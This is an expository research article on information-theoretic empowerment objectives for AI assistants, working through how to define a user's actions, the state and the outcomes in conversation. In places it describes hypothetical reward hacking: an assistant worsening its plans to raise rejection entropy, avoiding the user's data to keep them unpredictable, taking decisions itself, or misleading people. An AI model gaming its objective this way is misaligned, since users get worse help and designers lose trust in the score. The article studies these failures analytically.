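# User actions, states and outcomes in empowerment objectives for language assistants

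## What empowerment measures and what a conversation leaves undefined

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. Computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for animals and robots. Their idea was that an agent with no particular task should prefer situations in which it could do many different things. Later researchers applied the measure to assistance. They train an assistant to increase the empowerment of the person it works with, so the assistant doesn't have to find out what the person wants. Some of this work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Empowerment relates an action to a later outcome, given a present state. The early work used simulated rooms and mazes, whose builders defined all three, but a conversation has no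 predefined actions, states or outcomes, which makes the measure harder to apply.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is how unpredictable a variable is, in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

A choice among k equally likely options has log2 k bits of entropy. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a variable with ten equally likely outcomes, the example in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has about 3.32. Unequal odds lower the entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

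Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another. It equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy that remains in Y once X is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

In an invented example, a person sets a switch up or down with equal probability. One position should light a red lamp and the other a green one, but faulty wiring lights the wrong lamp one time in ten. For someone who cannot see the switch, the two colours are equally likely, so the colour has 1 bit of entropy. Seeing the switch reduces that to 0.47 bits. The mutual information between switch and lamp is the difference, 0.53 bits.

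Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between actions and later outcomes that any way of choosing actions could achieve. Suppose an electrician repairs the wiring so that the lamp always shows the color set on the switch, and the person sets the switch to red nine evenings in ten. The mutual information between switch and lamp is then 0.47 bits, the entropy of the switch setting. The capacity is 1 bit, which the same person would reach by choosing red and green equally often. Capacity therefore depends only on the wiring, while mutual information also depends on the person's habits.

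### Empowerment in a corridor and in an open room

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it senses afterwards:

empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all ways of choosing Aⁿ.

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions that starts at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's sensor reading n steps later, and n is the horizon. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not react while carrying it out. Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures potential influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, describe it as a potential flow of information, a measure of how much an agent could "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

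In a simple enough world the formula turns into a count. Let a person stand on a square grid with five possible actions, a step in each of four directions and standing still. Every step succeeds unless a wall is in the way, and the person perceives their own position and nothing else. Empowerment is then log2 of the number of different cells the person can occupy after n steps. For a grid without walls Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), give that number as 2n² + 2n + 1, and the same holds in an open room as long as the walls are more than n steps away. In a corridor one cell wide, two of the five actions run into a wall and leave the person standing, so the reachable cells number only 2n + 1. (The corridor figures below apply the paper's method to a case that the paper does not work out.)

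| Horizon n | Corridor: cells | Corridor: bits | Open room: cells | Open room: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.46 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 21 | 4.39 | 221 | 7.79 |

At a horizon of five, the person in the corridor and the person in the room can each attempt 3,125 sequences of moves, but they differ in how many distinct outcomes those sequences produce. Klyubin and his co-authors also mention the limiting case, in which a hundred different actions all lead to the same perceived result and empowerment is zero.

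The result depends heavily on what the sensor detects, as another experiment in the same paper shows. An agent with a horizon of five moves on an open grid that contains a box. If the box cannot move, it blocks a few paths, and empowerment near it falls from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. If the agent can push the box and the sensor detects the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because different final positions of the box count as different outcomes. If the agent can still push the box but the sensor no longer detects it, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, because the box's position is no longer part of the outcome.

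Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the same problem by asking whether turning a page with the left hand is a different action from turning it with the right. The two are one action if the outcome is just the page that lies open at the end, but two if it includes the sight and feel of the moving hand. They define the outcome by what the agent's sensors register, so an effect that the agent never notices, directly or indirectly, adds nothing to its empowerment. They add that any other variable downstream of the actions could replace the sensor reading, including the contents of the agent's memory.

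### From an agent's own influence to a human's

In assistance one party acts and the influence of another party counts. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants on a reward with two terms,

reward = ordinary reward + c × the human's empowerment,

where the weight c sets how much empowerment matters. Their reason was a weakness in the usual approach, goal inference, in which the assistant watches the person, guesses the goal and helps with that. A wrong guess can make the help worse than useless. An assistant that raises empowerment would clear a blocked hallway and let the person walk wherever they like.

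Their first test puts a simulated person in the centre of a grid with a heavy block on each side. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and blocks. In 100 trials with random goals, the person always reached the goal, after 4.8 steps on average. Goal inference was faster, with full success in 2.6 steps, when the assistant had two candidate goals and one of them was the true goal. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failed trials, the assistant had typically put a block on the goal and then waited for more evidence from a person who could no longer move towards it.

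Counting end states does not work where positions vary continuously. For Lunar Lander, a game in which the player and a computer copilot steer the same spacecraft, Du and her co-authors therefore replaced the count with the variance of the lander's final positions across ten random action sequences simulated from the current state. Twenty people who played with a copilot trained with this variance as a bonus landed successfully in 33% of attempts, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without it. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, however, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

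Hovering is expected under this stand-in for empowerment, because random trajectories that start close to the landing site all end in nearly the same place. A reviewer makes this point in the published NeurIPS reviews of *AvE* (2020) and adds a more general objection. Jaywalking has many possible outcomes, whereas using a pedestrian crossing almost certainly just gets a person to the other side, so a wheelchair that maximised the spread of outcomes might take its user into traffic. Mutual information avoids this defect because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which variance does not do. Du and colleagues concede that their stand-in assumes equal noise in all states.

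### Effective empowerment

People do not act at random, and they do not act so as to maximise a channel capacity either. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proposed to measure influence under the way the person actually behaves. They call the result effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

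In this formula, aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state at that time, and s⁺ is the state K steps later, where K is random. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a closely related quantity to evaluate software agents and gives K a geometric distribution, in which the probability of looking exactly k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. The average distance is nine steps at γ = 0.9 and ninety-nine at γ = 0.99. Nobody has to fix a single horizon, although choosing γ has much the same effect. The sum also uses γ to weight the influence that the person will have t steps from now by γᵗ, so an assistant earns reward for leading the person towards states where their actions will matter later.

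Effective empowerment drops the maximum over action distributions that the 2005 definition includes. Myers and his co-authors give a practical reason, which is that an assistant can observe what the person does but has no samples of what a more capable person might have done. Without the maximum, the quantity also depends on how the person behaves. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, which calls this version on-policy empowerment, stresses that classical empowerment depends only on the state, the dynamics and the set of actions. For example, suppose a walker in the open room goes straight ahead 80% of the time and takes each of the other four actions 5% of the time. At a horizon of one step, the capacity is still 2.32 bits, but the mutual information under the walker's own habits is 1.12 bits. If the walker always goes straight ahead, effective empowerment is zero in any room.

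This is an advantage for assistance because the assistant gains nothing by opening a door that the person never uses, so its help goes toward influence the person actually exercises. But mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the action, so an assistant can raise the score in two different ways. It can remove obstacles so that the person's choices have more effect, or it can bring the person to a point where their next choice is harder to predict. In a maze these tend to happen together, since an open junction offers more ways to go and people take more of them. This is less clear elsewhere, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

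The experimental results are encouraging but limited. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, assistants trained on effective empowerment scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for one trained with Du's method. The gaps were much smaller in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7, respectively. A program trained to imitate human players played the human's part in these games, and Myers and colleagues list the absence of real people as a limitation.

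### The link between influence and reward

Influence is of interest to an assistant's designer only if people use it to get what they want. Myers and his co-authors prove a theorem to this effect. They model a person who has a reward function, that is, a number for each state which expresses how much the person wants it, and they draw this function at random from a population of possible goals. The person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward). A high β means a reliable chooser. Write E for effective empowerment and J for the reward the person collects on average over all the goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, for γ close enough to 1,

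√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where e is 2.718. Read from right to left, the inequality puts a floor under the average reward: J is at least (e/β)√E. To pick illustrative numbers, with β = 10 and an effective empowerment of 1.44 bits (1 in the natural-logarithm units of the proof), the floor is 0.27.

The proof first shows that the actions cannot carry more information about the later state than they carry about the person's goal. As γ approaches 1, the later state is so far ahead that a particular action has no direct effect on it, and the two are related only because both depend on the goal. A person who chooses with limited reliability reveals the goal only to the extent that the available actions differ in reward, so the information can be bounded in terms of reward.

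Effective empowerment guarantees only a minimum for the average reward, J. Doubling it raises that minimum by a factor of 1.41, but J itself may not change. J also averages over all the goals in the population, so it can rise while one person with one goal loses. The authors mention a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that protected the family's options would be working against them.

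The theorem also rests on two assumptions about the environment. The first, which the paper calls skill coverage, is that goals are spread uniformly over states, so a person is equally likely to want any of them. The second, ergodicity, is that every state has a positive probability of being reached under some behaviour of the person and the assistant. Both assumptions are reasonable for a person walking around a small grid, but they become doubtful when the states are texts.

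The assumption that goals are spread uniformly fits text poorly. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different strings of a hundred tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish that no user would want. If length has no limit, a uniform spread over all strings does not exist. Song and colleagues also point out that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are different strings for the same situation. A uniform spread over strings would therefore give a wish that can be fulfilled in a thousand wordings a thousand times the weight of a wish that can be fulfilled in only one. Myers and his co-authors say that their argument also works for other distributions of goals, provided that the objective includes a correction in favour of the states people are more likely to want. For text,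 that correction would require a good deal of knowledge about what users want, and the appeal of empowerment was that an assistant could do without such knowledge.

The reachability assumption fails in a less obvious way. The proof relies on the later state settling into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where the process started or on the current action. The transcript, the full text of the conversation so far from both sides, never settles in this way because every message stays in it. A conversation that opened with a question about tax can never become one that opened with a poem. The literal assumption is weaker and might hold for texts of limited length, because a user and a model that give every token some probability can produce any such text from an empty page. The paper notes that an environment that restarts from time to time satisfies the assumption automatically, if it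 can restart in any of its states. A new chat doesn't meet this condition because it always starts from the same blank page.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that an assistant trained to maximise effective empowerment over texts would serve its users well, although none of this shows that it would serve them badly. Any case for such an assistant has to be based on what it would actually be rewarded for.

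### Three blanks and four candidates

Answering that question requires defining three variables. The action space is the set of moves the user can make. The grid had five, but a user with a keyboard can send any string, and it is unclear whether "thanks" and "thank you" are two moves or one. Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as a single logical action, but nobody can apply that rule before deciding which effects to look at. The state is what the calculation takes as given when it measures the influence of the user's next action. The transcript is the natural candidate, though it leaves out everything the user knows and has not typed. The outcome is the later variable over which the calculation measures the user's influence, and the box on the grid showed how much the result can depend on it. As in any application of empowerment, one must also choose a horizon and whether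 to measure capacity or actual behaviour.

There are four main candidates for the outcome. It may be the text the user writes next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in Empower, a method for training coding assistants to stop where the programmer's continuation becomes hard to predict. The outcome may instead be the assistant's reply, in which case users have influence to the extent that different messages produce different replies. It may be an event in the world, such as whether a tenant recovers her deposit. For outcomes of this kind, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a rival measure that starts from the probability that a person would attain a goal if they pursued it. Finally, the outcome may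 be what the user comes to believe and decide.

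## What counts as the user's action

To measure a user's influence over an outcome, one must first decide which of the things the user does count as actions. In a conversation, an action could be anything from a single token to a thought the user never types. The choice affects both the size of the empowerment score and which kinds of help the assistant is rewarded for.

### Tokens, suggestions and messages

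Researchers have already trained a language model using the smallest unit of user action. Ellis and colleagues model a programmer who works with a coding assistant. The assistant suggests some text, and the programmer accepts it and adds a token, rejects it and writes a different token, or declares the program finished. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this makes 100,001 possible actions, or at most 16.6 bits per turn. Nearly all of that comes from the choice of token, since accepting or rejecting adds at most 1 bit. It added less in their user study, where programmers accepted about 8% of the suggestions from the assistant trained with the new method, which gives the decision 0.4 bits of entropy.

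The training method's formula leaves out even these 0.4 bits. It uses the mutual information between the next token the programmer writes and the later text. The training data are finished programs with no record of suggestions, so Ellis and his co-authors assume the programmer would accept any suggestion that matches the finished program. The formula therefore doesn't reward an assistant for making its suggestions easy to check, although checking them takes up a good part of the programmer's time.

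Treating each token as an action suits code completion because the assistant can stop after any token. In a chat, the user sends a whole message at once, and many of its tokens are not decisions in any ordinary sense. Someone who types "thank" and then "you" has not made a second choice. Treating the whole message as the action avoids this problem but makes the set of possible actions enormous. A hundred-token message could in principle carry 1,561 bits, which is more than any user has to decide.

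### Paraphrases and the judge of sameness

Suppose a user wants a summary of a contract and can ask for it in a thousand ways. Counted as strings, these are a thousand actions carrying up to 9.97 bits, but the user has only one option, asking for the summary. The score depends on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome is the summary and every wording produces the same one, the mutual information is zero. If the outcome is the transcript, which includes the user's message, each wording produces a different transcript and all 9.97 bits count as influence.

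Language models usually fall somewhere between these cases because their replies vary with wording in ways that users do not intend. Suppose "keep it short" produces three sentences and "be brief" produces one, and a user who does not know this is equally likely to use either phrase. The mutual information between her message and the length of the reply is then 1 bit, because her wording affects the length even though she does not control it.

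The obvious remedy is to merge messages that mean the same. Write M for the message, f(M) for its meaning and Y for the outcome. Then

I(f(M); Y) ≤ I(M; Y),

so merging can only lower the score. It leaves the score unchanged if messages with the same meaning lead to each outcome with the same probability. In the example, merging the two phrases reduces 1 bit to zero, which seems right for a user who never chose the length.

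Someone still has to choose f. One approach treats a message as a speech act, something the user does by writing it, such as asking, ordering or correcting. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, analysed 1,193 conversations with chatbots and sorted the users' messages by what they asked the system to do into 57 request types, which they grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes. If each message gets one label, it can carry at most 5.83 bits when labelled by request type, 3.81 by strategy and 2.58 by mode. The user's measured influence in the same conversation therefore depends on how fine the labels are. The labels also leave out the subject matter, so requests to summarise a lease and to summarise a novel count as the same act.

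These researchers did not design their taxonomy to measure influence, but their experience shows how much judgment goes into the merging. One of them labelled all 1,247 user messages in a new set of conversations, and every message fitted the scheme. But they warn that some boundaries are subjective, such as the one between asking for an example and asking for creative writing. They also note that people can perform the same act for very different reasons.

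The reward depends on who judges whether two messages make the same request. Suppose a tenant asks for a firmer letter to her landlord but does not want an angrier one. If the judge treats "firmer" and "angrier" as the same request, the assistant can write an angry letter in both cases without losing any reward. If the judge treats them as different, the assistant can lose up to 1 bit by ignoring the difference. The tenant is the natural judge, but an assistant can hardly ask her about every message. Song and colleagues use a learned representation of text to decide which messages to merge, which raises further problems when that representation also has to define the state. The assistant is probably the least suitable judge, because training would then favour judgments that split one wish into many.

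### Plans, acts outside the chat and thoughts

A larger unit is a plan that the user carries out over many turns. Under the original definition of empowerment, an agent must fix this plan in advance, but hardly anyone converses that way. For example, a user who asks which documents an insurance claim needs has to wait for the answer before sending them. The appropriate unit would be a strategy, a rule that specifies what to send after each possible reply. The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of turns. With two possible messages and two possible replies at each turn, a user who sends three messages has 8 fixed sequences but 128 strategies.

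It is also doubtful that users have such strategies. Shelby and colleagues follow the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who described people as adapting to a machine from moment to moment instead of following a plan. The 899 conversations they used to build the taxonomy had a median of two user messages.

Much of what a user does in response to a reply happens outside the chat. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about an imagined AI system that recommended drug doses or placed students in computer science courses. They asked what participants would do with the information on the screen and identified 60 kinds of action. Direct interactions with the system came up 200 times. Acts outside it, such as calling a pharmacist, came up 270 times, and mental acts, such as comparing the output with one's own knowledge,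 came up 2,190 times. These proportions may not carry over to ordinary use, because the participants were thinking aloud about a mock-up, which brings out what people think more than what they do.

Counting only typed messages as the user's actions would bias an assistant. Suppose a tenant could settle a matter with her landlord by phone. The call would add nothing to her measured influence, so the assistant would have a reason to offer a series of letters instead. Counting the call removes that bias, but the assistant seldom learns that a call took place. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relies on a record of the human's actions. A cooking game supplies that record, but a chat includes only what the user types.

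Mental acts raise a different difficulty. One doctor answered that the action would be to trust the system more, and conceded that this was "not an active verb". That doubt seems justified, because an action in the formula must be something the person could have chosen to do differently. People can choose to weigh a reason or look for alternatives, but they cannot simply choose to trust a system, or to become frustrated with it, which Mansi and colleagues also list. Trust and frustration fit better among the outcomes. If they counted as actions, an assistant that persuaded its user to trust it would add to the list of things the user does. Weighing a reason is an action, and for many decisions it may be the most important one, but nobody can observe it, so developers could reward an assistant only for a guess about it.

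### Available, known and taken options

Designers also have to decide which actions to include, whatever the size of the unit. Available options are all the actions the user could physically take. Known options are those the user knows they can take, and taken options are those the user tends to take. Classical empowerment uses available options, and effective empowerment uses taken options.

Suppose the tenant's landlord has kept her deposit. She can accept the loss, write to the landlord or apply to a free dispute service, and each leads to a different result. She doesn't know about the dispute service until the assistant mentions it. The table shows her influence in bits.

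| Situation | Available | Known | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told; equally likely to accept the loss or write | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Told; equally likely to do any of the three | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Told; certain to apply to the service | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

If every act available to the user counts as an action, the assistant gets no extra reward for telling the tenant about the service. Channel capacity depends only on the possible actions and their effects, and telling her changes neither, because she could already have applied with the same result. For the same reason, the assistant loses no reward if it doesn't mention the service, or even if it tells her that no such service exists.

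If the user's actions are all those available to them, whether or not they know about them, the assistant would still earn a reward for creating an option. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that opens doors. Under this definition, unlocking a door counts, but mentioning that a door is already unlocked does not. Most of what a chat assistant does is more like mentioning an unlocked door than unlocking one.

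If the user's actions are the strings she can type, the correct application is among the tenant's actions even if she has never heard of that option, just as the right combination is among those anyone can dial on a safe. A defender of this reading could reply that an unknown option was not available to her, but "available" would then mean "known", which abandons the definition of actions as strings.

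A better defense of the available reading is that it protects options the user has no interest in at present, such as a right to sue that the tenant may need next year. It also does not require a theory of what she knows, and the assistant cannot raise the score by changing her beliefs or habits. These properties make the reading well suited to limiting what an assistant may take away from its user, but it provides very little motive for helping someone in conversation.

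Counting the options a user takes directs help to things people really do, but the last row of the table shows a weakness. Once the tenant knows about the service and is certain to use it, her next action is predictable, so the score falls from 1 bit to zero. The assistant gets no reward for that step, even though its advice solved her problem. Influence at later steps partly offsets this, since a tenant who has recovered her deposit may have more to decide next month.

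The same weakness affects people with steady preferences. A diner who reads a menu of twenty dishes and freely orders the lentils every time scores zero, the same as a diner in a restaurant that has only lentils left. Supporters of effective empowerment can answer that the theorem linking it to reward averages over many goals, and that orders do vary across all diners. But the score then describes diners as a group, and only if the state doesn't identify their habits. If the state includes a transcript showing that this diner always orders the lentils, the calculation conditions on that and the score drops again, so the assistant gains less from serving a user with steady habits as it learns those habits.

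Counting known options avoids both problems, though it needs more information. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes such a measure. It starts from goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that a person who pursued a given goal would reach it, and combines these probabilities over many possible goals. The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including what they know. The diner would get the fish if he wanted it, so his steady habit does not lower his score. For the tenant, if every attempt succeeds and delay does not matter, the formula gives the values in the "known" column, and the assistant's reward for telling her about the service is 0.58 bits.

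In a related result, Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot that can commit to its behaviour in advance has reason to do so when a person is unsure how it will behave, because the person can then plan around it. A robot that maximises channel capacity has no such reason, since its objective doesn't depend on what people believe. They offer only an "intuition" that their robot would provide useful information more generally. The tenant's case suggests that this intuition is correct when the information is true and the person acts on it.

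One serious objection is that the measure requires a model of how a user would pursue goals the user has never had, and an assistant has no observations of that. Another is that a reward for raising capability can favor false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might mislead people about one another's behavior if this helped them reach their goals. The assistant might also list more and more options, but this concern is less serious because their model assumes that people choose less well from long lists.

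Interviews by Mansi and colleagues give some support to the reading that counts known options as the user's actions. Recognising potential choices was among the most common uses of several kinds of information, and one doctor wanted the system to present alternatives for a patient who had not tolerated a drug. An assistant that mostly supplies information needs an objective that rewards informing the user. Of the three readings, only the known-options reading rewards this whether or not the user then behaves predictably.

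### When the assistant acts for the user

The discussion so far has assumed that the user performs the action, but assistants now also draft and send letters and book flights. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task, and points out that vague instructions leave an agent more discretion. When a user delegates a task, the user's action could be the instruction, the approval of a proposed step, or what the assistant does in the user's name.

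Write U for what the user tells the assistant, D for what the assistant does and Y for the outcome. If the user's words affect the outcome only through the assistant's deeds, then

I(D; Y) = I(U; Y) + I(D; Y | U).

The last term is the influence that comes from the assistant's own discretion. It is zero if the user dictates an email and names the recipient, because the instruction determines what the assistant does, but it may be large if the user says "sort out my travel". Treating the assistant's actions as the user's adds this term to the user's score, so an assistant could raise the score by making more of the decisions itself. A measure of the user's influence works better if it counts instructions, answers, approvals and corrections as the user's actions, and treats the assistant's actions as part of the process that connects the user's actions to the outcome.

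Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These shares depend on how a language model identified decisions and attributed them to the user or the agent. A single message led to about ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes more than 100. Messages from experts led to about twelve actions and those from novices to about five, and experts' sessions succeeded more often, so a long chain of actions is not a sign that the user has lost control.

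Whether a user is responsible for an action can be a separate question from whether she could influence it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which rates conversations for their potential to disempower users, assesses whether the user's own actions and those an AI takes on the user's behalf express the user's values. A person may have to answer for a booking whose details she did not choose, and may reasonably object that it was not what she wanted, but neither fact shows that she could have influenced it.

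Recent benchmarks distinguish more finely between instructions and actions. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives a model a user's instruction and a proposed action, and the model must decide whether to act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) distinguishes the instruction from the user's true intent and from a list of actions the user does not authorise. Its simulated user is busy, does not monitor the agent and only replies to the agent's messages, without adding new instructions. After the first instruction, this user can therefore act only when the agent asks something.

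### A one-word "yes"

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move her newsletter to another provider. The assistant proposes to export 4,000 addresses, close the old account and email every subscriber, and asks whether to go ahead. She types "yes", and the assistant takes a hundred actions.

If the user's action is a string, "yes" is one of a huge number of strings she could have typed. If it is an approval, "yes" is one of two options and carries at most 1 bit. A "yes" to renaming a file carries just as much, because mutual information doesn't measure how much the difference between outcomes matters. If the assistant's hundred actions count as hers, and each settles an even choice between two alternatives with a lasting effect, they add 100 bits after she agrees, even though the assistant made all of those choices.

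How much she decided also depends on how the assistant put the question. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that presenting a single plan excludes less intrusive ones from consideration. Perhaps the assistant could have moved the newsletter without closing the old account. If she could choose among three plans or refuse them all, her choice would carry up to 2 bits. But she could always have typed "yes, but keep the old account open". If every act available to her counts, the assistant gains nothing by showing her the other plans, for the same reason that it gained nothing by telling the tenant about the dispute service.

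If an objective counts the options users take, the value of an approval depends on how often users refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The entropy of these choices limits the value to 0.19 bits for a permission prompt and 0.96 bits for a plan. This difference fits a concern in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which classifies agents by the user's role and raises the question of how to prevent "meaningless approvals" when that role is to approve. But entropy is a poor measure of whether approvals are meaningful. It peaks when users refuse half the time, so if users reject 39% of an assistant's plans, the assistant could raise its score by making the plans somewhat worse.

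Heitzig and Potham give a better reason to ask for confirmation, which is that people make mistakes. In their model, a robot decides how many times a person must confirm an order before it obeys. Suppose the person picks the wrong option 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Their formula gives a goal-attainment capability of 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot asks once. Confirmation helps because it corrects errors. Channel capacity leaves out these errors, since it assumes the best possible way of choosing.

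The user may still act after she says "yes". If she can halt the assistant after any of the hundred actions, she has 101 stopping points to choose from, including refusing at the outset, which gives up to 6.66 bits. She won't interrupt if she doesn't know that she can, or if she has closed her laptop. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. At the highest level of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user is an observer who can monitor the agent but can intervene only with an emergency switch.

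A measure that includes interruption must treat silence as an action whenever the user is watching and could step in. But her silence looks the same in the session log whether she was watching or asleep. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent varies with risk, trust, time and fatigue, so a designer cannot assume a fixed level of attention. It also recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep those boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) suggests letting users set approval checkpoints in advance. If the newsletter's owner set a checkpoint before the old account is closed, she would have an action available at that point even if she had stopped watching, because the assistant would have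 to wait for her answer.

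## What counts as the state of the conversation

In I(A;Y|S), A is the user's action, Y is the outcome and S is the state. The bar means that the calculation compares only cases with the same state. In a conversation, the state could be the transcript alone, the transcript plus the relevant facts of the world, or both plus the user's beliefs, goals and memory. Effective empowerment drops to zero when the state includes everything that determines what the user does, so the most complete state may not be the best choice.

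### The transcript alone

The transcript is the most convenient state because the assistant already has it. Ellis and colleagues use the equivalent for code, which is the program text so far. A score based on the transcript reflects anything that either side has written. If the assistant mentions the dispute service, the state changes, and so does the estimate of what a tenant will do next. But two tenants with identical transcripts are in the same state, however different their situations are.

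Suppose the dispute service has a deadline that tenants don't know about. Half of the tenants who send a certain message are still in time, and half are too late. Each is equally likely to apply or do nothing, and applying recovers the deposit only for those who are in time. If the state is only the transcript, an application succeeds half the time, and the tenant's influence over the deposit is 0.31 bits. If the state also records whether the deadline has passed, the influence is 1 bit for a tenant who is in time and zero for one who is late, so the transcript-only figure is wrong for both.

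Missing facts can also make a user look influential when she isn't. Suppose half the tenants have heard from their landlord that he will return the deposit. They ask the assistant for a thank-you note, the others ask for a complaint, and neither letter affects what the landlord does. The request still carries 1 bit of information about whether the deposit comes back, because it reveals what the tenant already knew. If the state includes the landlord's decision, the figure is zero. Channel capacity avoids this error when its probabilities describe what would happen if a tenant sent a given letter regardless of what she had heard. Estimating those probabilities from ordinary chat logs would bring the error back.

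### Adding the facts of the world

Including the deadline and the landlord's decision in the state corrects both errors, but someone has to choose the relevant facts and find out what they are. The designer sets them in a simulation, but in real use the assistant has only the facts that the user has told it or that it has looked up.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids this difficulty by assuming that the person and the assistant share a single state, with no separate observations. The paper lists this as a limitation and warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer intended. In a chat, for example, an assistant might avoid opening the user's calendar or past conversations, because knowing less about the user makes them harder to predict, which can raise the assistant's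 score. A designer could prevent this by calculating the score from a record that the assistant doesn't control.

Even if the state includes every fact about the world outside the tenants' minds, it can be identical for two tenants who know different things, such as when a friend has told only one of them about the dispute service.

### Adding the user's beliefs, goals and memory

Including the user's mind in the state would distinguish these two tenants. It would also show why a tenant who wrongly believes that an application costs £500 never applies. But nobody can observe a mind directly, so the designer would have to infer its contents from the transcript or ask the user.

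In the work on effective empowerment, the outcome is itself a later state, so anything a designer adds to the state also becomes part of the outcome. If the state includes the user's memory, then her memory of sending a message counts as a lasting effect of sending it. A designer who cares only about the deposit has to define the outcome separately.

### The conditioning problem

A more serious difficulty remains even if the designer can read minds. It follows from the rule that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the action, which here means the entropy that remains once the state is known:

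I(A;Y|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|Y,S) ≤ H(A|S).

Ellis and colleagues apply this bound to the programmer's next token. The bound is zero if the state determines what the user will do. It was zero for the tenant who was certain to apply to the dispute service, and it can be zero for any user if the state includes their goals and knowledge.

People's goals don't perfectly predict their actions, but the remaining unpredictability doesn't help much. In the model from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, β measures how reliably a person picks the better action. Suppose she has two options, worth 1 and 0 to her. With β = 1 she picks the better one 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of entropy in her choice. With β = 5 she picks it 99% of the time, which leaves 0.06 bits. If the state includes her goal, the score can therefore be much higher for someone who often chooses badly than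 for someone who reliably gets what she wants.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for whole sequences of actions. For a single action, with G for the user's goal and the assumption that the goal affects the outcome only through the action, it reads

I(A;Y|S) = I(G;Y|S) + I(A;Y|G,S).

The first term on the right measures how much can be learned about the goal from the outcome. The second measures influence that the goal doesn't explain, which comes from exploration, noise or deliberate randomising. It is zero for anyone whose goal determines their action. They point out that pursuing a goal rationally tends to produce such fixed behaviour, whereas maximising this kind of information requires randomness.

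The same reasoning applies to a whole conversation. If a user has one of N equally likely goals throughout and always acts on it predictably, her actions can carry at most log2 N bits in total, or 4 bits for sixteen goals. If her first message explains exactly what she wants, it carries all 4 bits. Her later messages then add no information because they follow from the transcript, so even the transcript alone can be too complete to use as the state.

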